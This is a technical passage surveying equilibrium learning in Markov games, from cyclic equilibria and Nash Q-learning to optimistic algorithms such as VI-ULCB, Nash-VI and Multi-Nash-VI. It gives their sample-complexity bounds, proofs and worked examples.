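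Zinkevich and colleagues proposed using the cycle itself as a policy. A cyclic equilibrium is a finite list of stationary policies that the players follow in a fixed rotation, such that no player can gain by deviating at any point. Each round of value iteration builds on the values from the previous round, so the players must use the policies in reverse order, from the bottom of the table to the top. The rotation does not depend on past moves, unlike strategies such as tit-for-tat, which reward or punish them.

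Such cycles are common. In randomly generated turn-taking games, value iteration reached a stationary policy or a cycle of at most 100 policies 99.99% of the time. For games with simultaneous moves, Zinkevich and colleagues compared eight update rules. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the rules reached a stationary equilibrium. However, the rule that selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of games of this size.

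However, the cycles can be very long. For another two-state game, *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2006) reports a cycle of 4 policies at a discount factor of 2/3, 8 at 0.9 and 693,149 at 0.999999.

### Algorithms that still aim for a stationary equilibrium

The negative result does not rule out methods that store a policy alongside the values. Akchurina (2009) adapted replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which an action becomes more common if it earns more than the current average, but did not prove that the method converges. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2014) points out that the evidence is its convergence in a group of randomly generated games.

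Prasad and colleagues claimed a proof for their own method, ON-SGSP. Each player estimates every player's state values and keeps an explicit policy, and nobody solves a stage game. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, the learner computes for every player $j$ the error

$$e_j=r_j+\gamma V_j(s')-V_j(s),$$

which is positive if the move turned out better than expected. The learner uses these errors to correct the values quickly. It changes its policy more slowly, so that the values have time to catch up. It makes an action more likely if the errors that follow the action, summed over all players, are positive on average, and less likely if they are negative.

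The theorem assumes that every player runs ON-SGSP and sees all actions and rewards. It also requires that play can get from any state to any other under every policy. It does not cover the keep-or-send game that motivated it, because a player who always keeps holds that game in one state forever.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the update makes an action more likely whenever the action benefits the player who takes it, but the update depends on the sum of all players' gains and losses. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Near mutual cooperation, a player who defects gains 2 and the other loses 3. The sum is −1, so the update makes defection less likely. ON-SGSP can therefore converge to mutual cooperation, which is not a Nash equilibrium. The assumption holds when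 all players receive the same rewards.

Prasad and colleagues compared ON-SGSP with Nash Q-learning in two experiments. The first was a single-state game with three actions per player. Over 100 runs, ON-SGSP reached an equilibrium every time, while Nash Q-learning failed to reach one in 95. The second was a game with 810,000 states that rewarded two players for staying close together on a 30×30 grid. ON-SGSP brought them into a 4×4 area and Nash Q-learning into an 8×8 area. Fifty million iterations took ON-SGSP about 42 minutes and Nash Q-learning nearly 50 hours, because Nash Q-learning solved a stage game at every iteration. Both players in the grid game receive identical rewards, so this experiment does not test ON-SGSP where the players' interests conflict.

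### With a last step, any stage equilibrium will do

The finite-sample literature instead studies games that last $H$ steps, with policies that may depend on the step. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) calls these nonstationary Markov policies. In this setting, backward induction produces a Nash equilibrium whichever stage equilibria the solver returns.

As in the background section, the procedure starts from $V_{i,H+1}=0$ and computes the stage-game payoffs $Q_{i,h}(s,a)$ from the immediate rewards and the values $V_{i,h+1}$. Let the players follow any Nash equilibrium $\sigma$ of the stage game at $(s,h)$, and let $V_{i,h}(s)$ be player $i$'s payoff under $\sigma$. We claim that no player can get more than $V_{i,h}(s)$ by deviating from step $h$ onwards.

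After the last step there is nothing to gain, so the claim holds at $H+1$. Suppose it holds at $h+1$, and let player $i$ deviate in any way from step $h$, starting with some distribution $\mu$ over actions. Whatever state $s'$ follows, player $i$ gets at most $V_{i,h+1}(s')$ from there. The total is therefore at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\mu,\;a_{-i}\sim\sigma_{-i}}\,Q_{i,h}(s,a)\;\le\;V_{i,h}(s),$$

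where the inequality holds because $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This proves the claim at $h$, and repeating the step proves it for the whole game.

Hu and Wellman needed global optimal points or saddle points because they had to compare the equilibria of two different tables. The induction in the later guarantees only compares an equilibrium with deviations from it in the same table, so similar tables need not have similar equilibrium payoffs.

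Value iteration in the keep-or-send game performs the same calculation. After $T$ rounds, it has solved the discounted game that stops after $T$ steps, and the policies from those rounds, played in reverse order, form an exact equilibrium of that game. They are also nearly an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game, because the discounted rewards after step $T$ total at most $12\cdot 0.75^T$, or about 0.04 for $T=20$. The method fails only if the last round's policy must be used at every step.

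### Swinging Q-values without any regret

Later guarantees also define success differently. A bound on Nash regret requires the policies played to have small best-response gaps, without requiring the Q-tables to converge. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023), in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that their algorithm therefore does not need the special stage equilibria of the 2003 theorem.

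A two-step game shows how differently the tables and the gap can behave. Only player 1 acts at the first step. Player 1 can take a guaranteed payoff of 1.2, which ends the game and leaves player 2 with nothing, or continue to the two-by-two game from the background section. Suppose the players know the game, and the stage solver returns "both L" in odd episodes and "both R" in even ones.

| Episodes | Second-step equilibrium | Q-values of continuing | Player 1's first move | Payoffs |
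|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Both L | 2, 1 | Continue | 2, 1 |
| Even | Both R | 1, 2 | Take 1.2 | 1.2, 0 |

The Q-values of continuing keep alternating between (2, 1) and (1, 2), yet every episode's policy is an exact Nash equilibrium. In odd episodes, player 1 could get only 1.2 by stopping, and either player would get 0 by switching to R. In even episodes, player 1 could get at most 1 by continuing, and player 2 cannot affect the outcome. The best-response gap and the Nash regret are both zero in every episode.

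Forcing the table to converge would increase the regret. The original Nash Q-learning update, with a shrinking learning rate, averages the swings, so both players' Q-values for continuing approach 1.5. Player 1 then continues in every episode. In even episodes, both players then play R, and player 1 gets 1 instead of the available 1.2, so the regret grows by 0.2 every second episode. The induction avoids this because it computes the first-step values from the same stage equilibrium that the players will use in that episode.

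### What the new guarantee leaves out

The guarantee allows the policy to change from episode to episode, and each player's payoff can change with it. In the example, player 1 gets 2 in one episode and 1.2 in the next, and both payoffs remain possible however much more data is collected.

The players must also use the same selection rule. If player 1 expects "both L" and player 2 expects "both R", player 1 continues and both get nothing. Player 1 could have received 1.2 by stopping, so the gap is 1.2.

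The guarantee also doesn't cover infinite play with a policy that depends only on the state. The players must all know the current step, and the program must store a separate policy for each step. When the tables are estimated from data, a small error can also make the solver switch to a different equilibrium, which complicates the statistical proofs.

### Is an equilibrium worth learning?

Shoham, Powers and Grenager object to the goal itself. In their 2003 survey, Shoham and colleagues asked what question Nash Q-learning was meant to answer. They described four well-defined research programmes:

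- explaining how people learn;
- controlling a team of machines that share a designer;
- finding learning strategies that are in equilibrium with one another;
- designing the best agent for a given class of opponents.

They concluded that Nash Q-learning fits none of them, and they favoured the last for AI.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate the objection with a repeated game:

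| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is always better for player 1 in a single round, so the only equilibrium of the stage game is Down and Left, with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 1 for the opponent. But if player 1 keeps playing Up, an attentive opponent can learn to answer with Right, which raises the payoffs to 3 and 2. A learner that computes the stage equilibrium in each round never discovers this. The article also notes that players do not win rock-paper-scissors tournaments by randomizing evenly. Equilibria still have a role, according to the article, and are likely to be more useful in simple games that the players repeat many times.

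Prasad and colleagues reply that their work matters if one accepts equilibrium as the goal, but this does not answer the objection. A better reply is that the algorithm is a solver that computes policies for a game whose rules it must learn from samples. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo say they are mainly concerned with this use of their algorithm. A solver controls all the players centrally, which answers the earlier objections about coordination and about play before learning has finished. The 2006 article itself recognizes computing solutions of a game as a legitimate purpose of learning algorithms.

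This reply justifies the computation, but it does not show that the result is a good way to play against unfamiliar opponents in games that are not zero-sum. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, still considers Nash equilibrium an inadequate learning target for general-sum problems.

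## How did optimism bring finite-sample bounds to two-player zero-sum games?

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria of a stage game have the same value, so it does not matter which one the stage solver returns. The remaining difficulty is exploration. Hu and Wellman's theorem assumes that the players try every joint action in every state infinitely often, but it does not provide a way to ensure this. A bound on the number of episodes requires a method for collecting the data. The first papers to prove such bounds, from 2020 onwards, used optimism, which means raising uncertain estimates so that the learner favours actions it has rarely tried.

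In this section, player 1 receives the reward and player 2 receives its negative. One Q-function therefore serves both players. Player 1 tries to maximize the total reward, and player 2 tries to minimize it. $V^*_h(s)$ is the equilibrium value of state $s$ at step $h$. The gap is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating.

### Optimism from a visit count

Consider a single learner first. Suppose it has tried an action $t$ times in some state and averaged the totals that followed, each between 0 and $H$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average is within

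$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $H=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 1.6 after 100 tries and 0.8 after 400. The learner adds this amount, the bonus, to the average. The raised estimate is then almost certainly above the truth.

The learner takes the action with the highest raised estimate. That estimate is at least the best action's true value, because the best action's own raised estimate is. The learner's loss is therefore at most the difference between the chosen action's raised estimate and its true value, which is at most twice the bonus. The learner can choose a bad action only while that action's bonus is large, and each try shrinks the bonus.

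This argument also gives the number of episodes. Suppose that the table has $m$ entries at each step and that the bonus after $t$ visits is $\sqrt{c\,\iota/t}$, where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. Since $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n\le 2\sqrt n$, the bonuses at one step add up to at most $2\sqrt{c\,m\,\iota K}$ over $K$ episodes, with the worst case being visits spread evenly over the entries. Adding up all $H$ steps and dividing by $K$ gives an average loss of order $H\sqrt{c\,m\,\iota/K}$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ after about

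$$K\approx\frac{H^2\,c\,m\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. In a two-player game, the table needs an entry for every joint action, so $m=SA_1A_2$. The algorithms below differ mainly in $c$, which measures how large a bonus their proofs need.

### Two estimates make a general-sum game

A raised estimate is optimistic for player 1 but pessimistic for player 2, who wants the total reward to be small. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep an upper estimate $\overline Q$, with the bonus added, and a lower estimate $\underline Q$, with the bonus subtracted. Player 1 plans with $\overline Q$ and player 2 with $\underline Q$.

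Each player's greedy action depends on what the other player does, so the two policies have to be best replies to each other. This makes them an equilibrium of the stage game in which player 1's payoff is $\overline Q$ and player 2's payoff is $-\underline Q$. These payoffs add up to $\overline Q-\underline Q$, which is zero only where the learner has no uncertainty left, so the stage game is general-sum even though the original game is zero-sum.

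For example, take a state at the last step where the players know three of the four rewards, and have never tried the fourth joint action:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays L** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Player 1 plays R** | 0.3 | between 0 and 1 |

Player 2 assumes the unknown reward is 0, so it prefers R whatever player 1 does. Player 1 assumes the reward is 1, so its best response to R is also R. The only equilibrium is therefore the untried joint action (R, R), and both players explore it. If its reward turns out to be 0.5, both players use that estimate and the game is zero-sum again. In the new equilibrium, player 1 plays L with probability 1/2, player 2 plays L with probability 1/4, and the value of the game is 0.45.

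### VI-ULCB

Bai and Jin's algorithm, Value Iteration with Upper/Lower Confidence Bounds (VI-ULCB), is model-based. It estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies $\hat P_h$ and plans with them before every episode. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

$$\overline Q_h=\min\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\beta_t,\;H\},\qquad \underline Q_h=\max\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\beta_t,\;0\}$$

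for every state and joint action, where $\hat P_h V$ is the average of $V$ over the estimated next states. It then solves each stage game $(\overline Q_h,\underline Q_h)$ for a Nash equilibrium $(\mu_h,\nu_h)$ and averages the two tables under that equilibrium to get $\overline V_h$ and $\underline V_h$. The players follow these policies for one episode, and the program updates its counts.

To bound the gap of $(\mu,\nu)$, $\overline V$ must be at least what player 1 could get by best responding to $\nu$, and $\underline V$ must be at most what player 1 gets from $\mu$ when player 2 best responds. These conditions are stronger than bracketing the equilibrium value, and they imply that the gap is at most $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$.

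This requirement makes the bonus large. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen before the data arrive, but the best-response value depends on $\nu$, which the program computed from the same data as $\hat P$. VI-ULCB therefore uses a bonus that covers every possible value function. The errors in $\hat P$, summed over the $S$ possible next states, can reach about $\sqrt{S/t}$, and values can be as large as $H$, so the bonus is $\beta_t=c\sqrt{H^2S\iota/t}$ for some constant $c$. By the formula above, the algorithm needs about $H^4S^2A_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

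VI-ULCB's other weakness is computation, because it has to find Nash equilibria of general-sum stage games. That problem is PPAD-complete, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm is known and researchers generally expect none, whereas a linear program solves a zero-sum stage game quickly. Bai and Jin note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds an equilibrium quickly in practice. In turn-based games such as Go, only one player chooses at each step, so the stage solver just takes a maximum or minimum, and $A_1+A_2$ replaces $A_1A_2$ in the bound.

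Bai and Jin also propose VI-Explore, which always runs in polynomial time. It first explores without regard to rewards, then solves the estimated game, whose stage games are zero-sum. The leading term of its bound is larger by a factor of $H$. The bound also has a term of $H^7S^4A_1A_2/\varepsilon$, which is $10^{17}$ episodes when there are 10 steps per episode, 100 states, 10 actions per player and $\varepsilon=1$.

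Giving each player a separate algorithm that does well against any opponent could avoid stage games, but such an algorithm probably can't run in polynomial time. If both players' total rewards came close to those of the best fixed policy in hindsight, their average policies would form an approximate equilibrium. However, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm with this guarantee would also solve "learning parity with noise", a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. The paper's construction needs only two states and two actions per player.

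### Why the marginals of a CCE suffice

The next two algorithms replace the Nash equilibrium of the stage game with a coarse correlated equilibrium, an idea that Liu and colleagues credit to a 2020 paper by Xie and colleagues on games with linear features. For the pair $(\overline Q,\underline Q)$, a CCE is a distribution $\pi$ over joint actions such that

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\overline Q(a_1,a_2)\ge\max_{a_1'}\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\overline Q(a_1',a_2),\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi}\,\underline Q(a_1,a_2)\le\min_{a_2'}\mathbb E_{\pi}\,\underline Q(a_1,a_2').$$

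These are $A_1+A_2$ linear inequalities in the $A_1A_2$ probabilities of $\pi$, so a linear program finds a solution in polynomial time. Nash equilibrium also requires $\pi$ to be a product of two independent strategies, which is not a linear constraint.

The answer may be correlated, while the goal is a pair of independent policies. In a zero-sum game, it is enough to split $\pi$ into its marginals $\mu$ and $\nu$, the separate distributions of $a_1$ and $a_2$. To see this, suppose first that both estimates equal the true $Q$, and let $v=\mathbb E_\pi Q$. The two conditions become

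$$\max_{a_1'}\mathbb E_{a_2\sim\nu}\,Q(a_1',a_2)\;\le\;v\;\le\;\min_{a_2'}\mathbb E_{a_1\sim\mu}\,Q(a_1,a_2').$$

The left side means that player 1 cannot get more than $v$ against $\nu$, and the right side means that $\mu$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$ whatever player 2 does. If the players follow $\mu$ and $\nu$ independently, player 1 therefore gets exactly $v$. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so $(\mu,\nu)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

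While the estimates still differ, the same two conditions bound the gap of the marginals in this stage game. If $\underline Q\le Q\le\overline Q$, player 1 can get at most $\overline V=\mathbb E_\pi\overline Q$ against $\nu$, and $\mu$ guarantees player 1 at least $\underline V=\mathbb E_\pi\underline Q$. The gap is therefore at most $\overline V-\underline V$, which shrinks as data accumulate.

The argument requires one player to maximize the same payoff that the other minimizes. In the general-sum two-by-two game from the background section, a public coin toss between "both L" and "both R" is a CCE, but its marginals are two private coin tosses, which have a gap of 1/4.

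### Optimistic Nash Q-learning

Bai, Jin and Yu's first algorithm is the closest relative of Hu and Wellman's. It stores Q-values but no estimate of the transition probabilities. The upper table starts at $H$ and the lower one at 0. When the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, receive $r$ and arrive in $s'$, the program updates

$$\overline Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\big(r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),$$

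$$\underline Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\underline Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\big(r+\underline V_{h+1}(s')-\beta_t\big),$$

$$\alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},\qquad \beta_t=c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}}.$$

It then computes a CCE of the two tables at $s$ and uses it to update $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$. During learning, the players draw their joint action from this CCE, so they have to coordinate.

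The learning rate favours recent visits. With $H=10$, after 100 visits to an entry, the last ten carry about two thirds of the weight and the first fifty together carry less than 0.1%. Early targets get little weight because they contain poor estimates of the next step's value. With a plain average, $\alpha_t=1/t$, those errors would grow by a logarithmic factor at every step back from the end of the episode. With the chosen rate, they grow by a factor of only $1+1/H$ per step, and by a factor of less than $e$ over the whole episode.

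The drawback is that only about $t/H$ of the $t$ samples effectively count. The squared bonus must therefore be $H$ times larger, with $H^3$ where Hoeffding's inequality would give $H^2$. Bai and colleagues explain that the bonus does not contain $S$ because the algorithm uses each sample only once, in a target whose value function does not depend on that sample, so the bonus does not have to cover every possible value function. The formula gives $H^5SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

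The proof shows only that the equilibrium value $V^*$ lies between $\underline V$ and $\overline V$, so the tables alone do not guarantee good policies. Each entry of $\overline Q_h$ averages targets from many past episodes, in which the players followed different policies at the next step, so it may be lower than the most player 1 could gain against player 2's current policy.

Bai and colleagues solve this by building a policy that repeats the averaging, which they call a certified policy. For player 1, it works as follows:

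1. Pick one of the $K$ training episodes at random and call it $k$.
2. At the current step, play according to player 1's marginal policy from episode $k$, and observe player 2's action.
3. Find the $t$ visits to this state and joint action, at this step, that took place before episode $k$. Pick one of them, with the probabilities that the learning rate gave to their targets.
4. Let $k$ be the episode of that visit, and go to the next step.

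Suppose $H=10$ and the policy starts from episode 700. The joint action just played occurred in the same state and at the same step in episodes 12, 305 and 680. The policy then continues with episode 680 with probability 85%, episode 305 with 14% and episode 12 with 1%. Player 2's certified policy works the same way. The pair's gap is at most the average of $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$ over all training episodes.

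Certified policies are awkward to use because they depend on the opponent's past actions as well as on the state, and running them requires the policies of all $K$ episodes. Each episode changes the policy in one state per step, so storing only the changes still takes $HK$ distributions for each player, or ten billion with ten steps and a billion episodes.

### Nash-VI

Optimistic Nash Value Iteration (Nash-VI), the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, returns to planning with estimated transition probabilities. It differs from VI-ULCB in taking a CCE at each stage and in using a second bonus,

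$$\gamma_h(s,a)=\frac{c}{H}\,\hat P_h\big(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}\big)(s,a),$$

which is a small multiple of the estimated gap at the next step. The program adds $\beta+\gamma$ to the upper estimate and subtracts it from the lower one.

The second bonus removes the factor $S$ that made VI-ULCB expensive. The error to be covered is $(\hat P-P)V^{\dagger,\nu}$, where $V^{\dagger,\nu}$ is player 1's best-response value at the next step. Liu and colleagues split it in two:

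$$(\hat P-P)V^{\dagger,\nu}=(\hat P-P)V^*+(\hat P-P)(V^{\dagger,\nu}-V^*).$$

The equilibrium value $V^*$ belongs to the true game and does not depend on the data, so an ordinary bonus of $\sqrt{H^2\iota/t}$ covers the first part. The second part does depend on the data, but $V^{\dagger,\nu}$ and $V^*$ both lie between $\underline V$ and $\overline V$, so their difference is small wherever the bracket is narrow. For each possible next state $s'$, the error in the estimated probability is, up to constants, at most

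$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat P(s')\,\iota}{t}}+\frac{\iota}{t}\;\le\;\frac{\hat P(s')}{H}+\frac{2H\iota}{t}.$$

Multiplying by the width of the bracket, which is at most $H$, and summing over the $S$ next states gives two terms. The first is $\hat P(\overline V-\underline V)/H$, which $\gamma$ covers. The second is of order $H^2S\iota/t$ and goes into $\beta$. The factor $S$ now multiplies $1/t$ instead of $1/\sqrt t$, so it matters less as visits accumulate. The second bonus, $\gamma$, widens the bracket by a factor of only $1+O(1/H)$ per step, which compounds to a constant factor over $H$ steps. This brings the leading term to $H^4SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$.

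Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's saves another factor of $H$. Hoeffding's bonus allows for the worst possible variance, of order $H^2$, at every step. Bernstein's inequality uses the estimated variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the next state's value, which gives a bonus whose main term is $\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2\iota/t}$. Over an episode, these variances add up to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$, so they average at most $H$ per step. Putting $c=H$ into the formula gives $H^3SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$.

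Nash-VI outputs the marginal policies from the episode with the smallest $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$. These policies depend only on the state and step, so they are much easier to store than certified policies. The algorithm also computes this difference, which with high probability is an upper bound on the policies' gap. Nash-VI also has a regret bound, which Nash Q-learning lacks. The regret bound sums the gaps of the marginal policies, although the actions during training are drawn from the CCE, which can correlate the two players' actions.

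### The bounds compared

The table also includes Nash V-learning, the second algorithm of Bai and colleagues, which stores values for states rather than joint actions. The example ignores constants and logarithms and uses $H=10$, $S=100$, $A_1=A_2=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, which is a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

| Algorithm | Equilibrium computed at each stage | Episodes, leading term | Example |
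|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | Nash, general-sum | $H^4S^2A_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | CCE | $H^5SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |
| Nash-VI | CCE | $H^3SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ |
| Nash V-learning | None | $H^6S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\cdot10^9$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | | $H^3S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\cdot10^6$ |

The lower bound comes from single-agent learning. If player 2 has only one action, the game is an MDP, for which any algorithm needs on the order of $H^3SA_1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. The same holds with the players exchanged, and the larger of $A_1$ and $A_2$ is at least half their sum. (Bai and Jin's own table has $H^2$ here, but the later papers give $H^3$.)

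The figure for Nash-VI is misleading at this accuracy because it omits the theorem's second term, $H^3S^2A_1A_2/\varepsilon$, mentioned in the background section. This term contains the extra factor $S$ from the transition errors. In the example it is $10^9$, a hundred times the leading term, so Nash-VI's guarantee is no better than that of Nash Q-learning. Nash-VI has the better guarantee at finer accuracy. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, both of its terms are $10^{11}$, while Nash Q-learning needs $10^{13}$ episodes.

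Nash V-learning has the larger bound here because, with only ten actions per player, its extra factor of $H$ outweighs its better dependence on the number of actions. With 100 actions each, the bounds are $2\cdot10^{10}$ episodes for Nash V-learning and $10^{11}$ for Nash Q-learning.

### Where the bound stands in 2026

Later work has improved both model-free algorithms. In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023) reduced the leading term of Nash Q-learning's sample bound to $H^3SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$, the same as for Nash-VI. Their algorithm splits the next step's value into a reference value, which it eventually freezes, and the difference from that reference. It can estimate the frozen reference value from all samples, and it has to rely on recent samples only for the difference, which is small.

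In single-agent learning, the latest upper estimate is also the lowest so far, so it is a natural reference. In a game, the upper value can rise even when no entry of the upper table does, because the solver may return a different CCE. Feng and colleagues therefore use the pair of upper and lower values with the smallest difference so far as the reference.

The improvement takes effect only when $\varepsilon$ is extremely small, because the proof's error bound also contains a term of $S^2(A_1A_2)^{3/2}H^8(HK)^{1/4}$. In the example, this term, averaged over the episodes, falls below $\varepsilon=1$ only after about $10^{20}$ episodes. Another lemma in the paper implies that the algorithm never needs more than about $H^5SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so in practical ranges it has the same guarantee as the original Nash Q-learning.

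For V-learning, Feng and colleagues report an improved bound of $H^5S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$. They attribute one of its two excess factors of $H$ to the subroutine that picks actions, and suggest that their reference technique could remove the other. So for a learner that must explore by playing, the best of these leading terms have either the optimal $H^3$ or the optimal $A_1+A_2$, but not both. In the example, the first is $10^7$ episodes and the second is $2\cdot10^8$, while the lower bound is $2\cdot10^6$.

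Results for other ways of collecting data suggest that the product $A_1A_2$ is not inherent to zero-sum games. One example is a generative model, a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and joint action on request. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) gives an algorithm for this setting that needs about $H^4S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors and equals the number of samples in $H^3S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to choosing samples adaptively from each player's point of view. Sampling every joint action equally often and then solving the estimated game takes $H^4SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

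The sum $A_1+A_2$ also suffices for learning from a fixed set of past games. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) prove an optimal bound for discounted games that is proportional to $S(A_1+A_2)$ times a coefficient for how well the data cover the relevant play.

But Liu and colleagues prove that a learner that explores without seeing rewards needs at least on the order of $H^2SA_1A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which scales with the product $A_1A_2$. An algorithm whose episode count scales with the sum $A_1 + A_2$ must therefore use rewards to decide which joint actions to skip.

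Other recent papers change the method or the setting but not the leading term. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches Nash-VI's sample complexity without storing Nash-VI's table of transition counts, which has $HS^2A_1A_2$ entries, or ten million in the example. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) replaces the bonus with posterior sampling, in which the learner draws a random game from those that fit the data and plays that game's equilibrium. The expected regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

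*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) studies games whose transition probabilities may shift within known limits. For the tabular case, it proves a regret bound of order $H^2S\sqrt{A_1A_2K}$, which corresponds to the number of episodes VI-ULCB needs. If the stage solver is only approximate, with an error of up to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{eq}}$ in each stage solution, the bound grows by $HK\varepsilon_{\mathrm{eq}}$. That adds $H\varepsilon_{\mathrm{eq}}$ per episode, which more data does not reduce. With ten steps and a target of $\varepsilon=1$, the solver's error must stay below 0.1.

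## How many episodes does Nash equilibrium take in a tabular game with many players?

In a general-sum game, the marginals of a CCE need not form a Nash equilibrium, so an algorithm for learning a Nash equilibrium has to compute one at each stage. Multi-Nash-VI, which Liu and colleagues published alongside Nash-VI, does this. The number of episodes in its guarantee grows with the product of all the players' action counts.

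### Multi-Nash-VI

The algorithm extends VI-ULCB to $n$ players, with an upper and a lower table for every player $i$. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step:

1. As in VI-ULCB, it computes $\overline Q_{i,h}$ and $\underline Q_{i,h}$ from player $i$'s reward and the estimated values of the next state, with the bonus $\beta_t=c\sqrt{H^2S\iota/t}$ added to the upper table and subtracted from the lower one. Both stay between 0 and $H$, and untried joint actions keep the values $H$ and 0.

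2. In every state, it finds a Nash equilibrium $\pi_h$ of the stage game whose payoffs are the upper tables $\overline Q_{1,h},\dots,\overline Q_{n,h}$.

3. It averages each player's two tables under $\pi_h$ to get $\overline V_{i,h}$ and $\underline V_{i,h}$.

The players then follow $\pi$ for one episode, and the algorithm updates its counts. After the last episode, it outputs the policy from the episode with the smallest $\max_i\big(\overline V_{i,1}(s_1)-\underline V_{i,1}(s_1)\big)$. In a two-player zero-sum game, the stage games are the same as VI-ULCB's, because player 2's optimistic payoff is $-\underline Q$.

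With high probability, the output is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium after about

$$\frac{H^4S^2\prod_{i=1}^n A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. The Nash regret is of order $H^2S\sqrt{K\prod_i A_i}$. The same bounds hold for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria if the stage solver returns those instead.

Optimism leads players to untried joint actions less reliably than it leads a single agent to untried actions. Suppose that at the last step "both L" gives player 1 a reward of 1 and player 2 a reward of 0.5, mismatched actions give both players 0, and nobody has tried "both R". The upper tables give "both R" high values for both players, and it is an equilibrium there, but so is "both L". If the solver always returns "both L", the players never learn the rewards for "both R". The guarantee still holds, since neither player can gain by deviating alone from "both L".

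### The proof, and why it needs S²

The proof shows that $\overline V_i$ is at least player $i$'s best-response value $V_i^\dagger$ against the other players' current policies, and that $\underline V_i$ is at most player $i$'s value under the current joint policy. The gap is therefore at most the largest difference between $\overline V_i$ and $\underline V_i$.

The argument for the upper value is an induction from the last step. Unless the cap $H$ applies, in which case there is nothing to prove,

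$$\overline Q_{i,h}-Q^\dagger_{i,h}=\hat P_h\big(\overline V_{i,h+1}-V^\dagger_{i,h+1}\big)+(\hat P_h-P_h)V^\dagger_{i,h+1}+\beta_t.$$

The first term is not negative if the claim holds at step $h+1$, and the bonus is large enough to cover the second term. So $\overline Q_{i,h}\ge Q^\dagger_{i,h}$ for every joint action. Since $\pi_h$ is a Nash equilibrium of the upper tables, $\overline V_{i,h}$ is the most that player $i$ could get in $\overline Q_{i,h}$ against the others' strategies, and this is at least $V^\dagger_{i,h}$. As in backward induction with known rules, the argument compares player $i$'s options within one table, so it works for any stage equilibrium.

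The difference between the upper and lower values grows by a few bonuses per step. All players share the same counts and bonus, so one calculation bounds this difference for every player, and the number of players adds no separate factor. With $m=S\prod_iA_i$ table entries per step and $c=H^2S$, the formula from the zero-sum section gives the number of episodes in the theorem.

One factor of $S$ is thus the size of the table, and the other comes from the bonus. Nash-VI avoided the second by splitting the best-response value into the equilibrium value $V^*$, which does not depend on the data, and a remainder that shrinks with more data. A general-sum game may have many equilibrium values, so the remainder need not shrink even if one equilibrium of the true game is fixed as the reference. In the two-by-two game from the background section, suppose the reference is "both L", which is worth 2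 to player 1. If the solver returns "both R", player 1's upper and lower values converge to 1, and the distance to the reference stays at 1 however much data there is.

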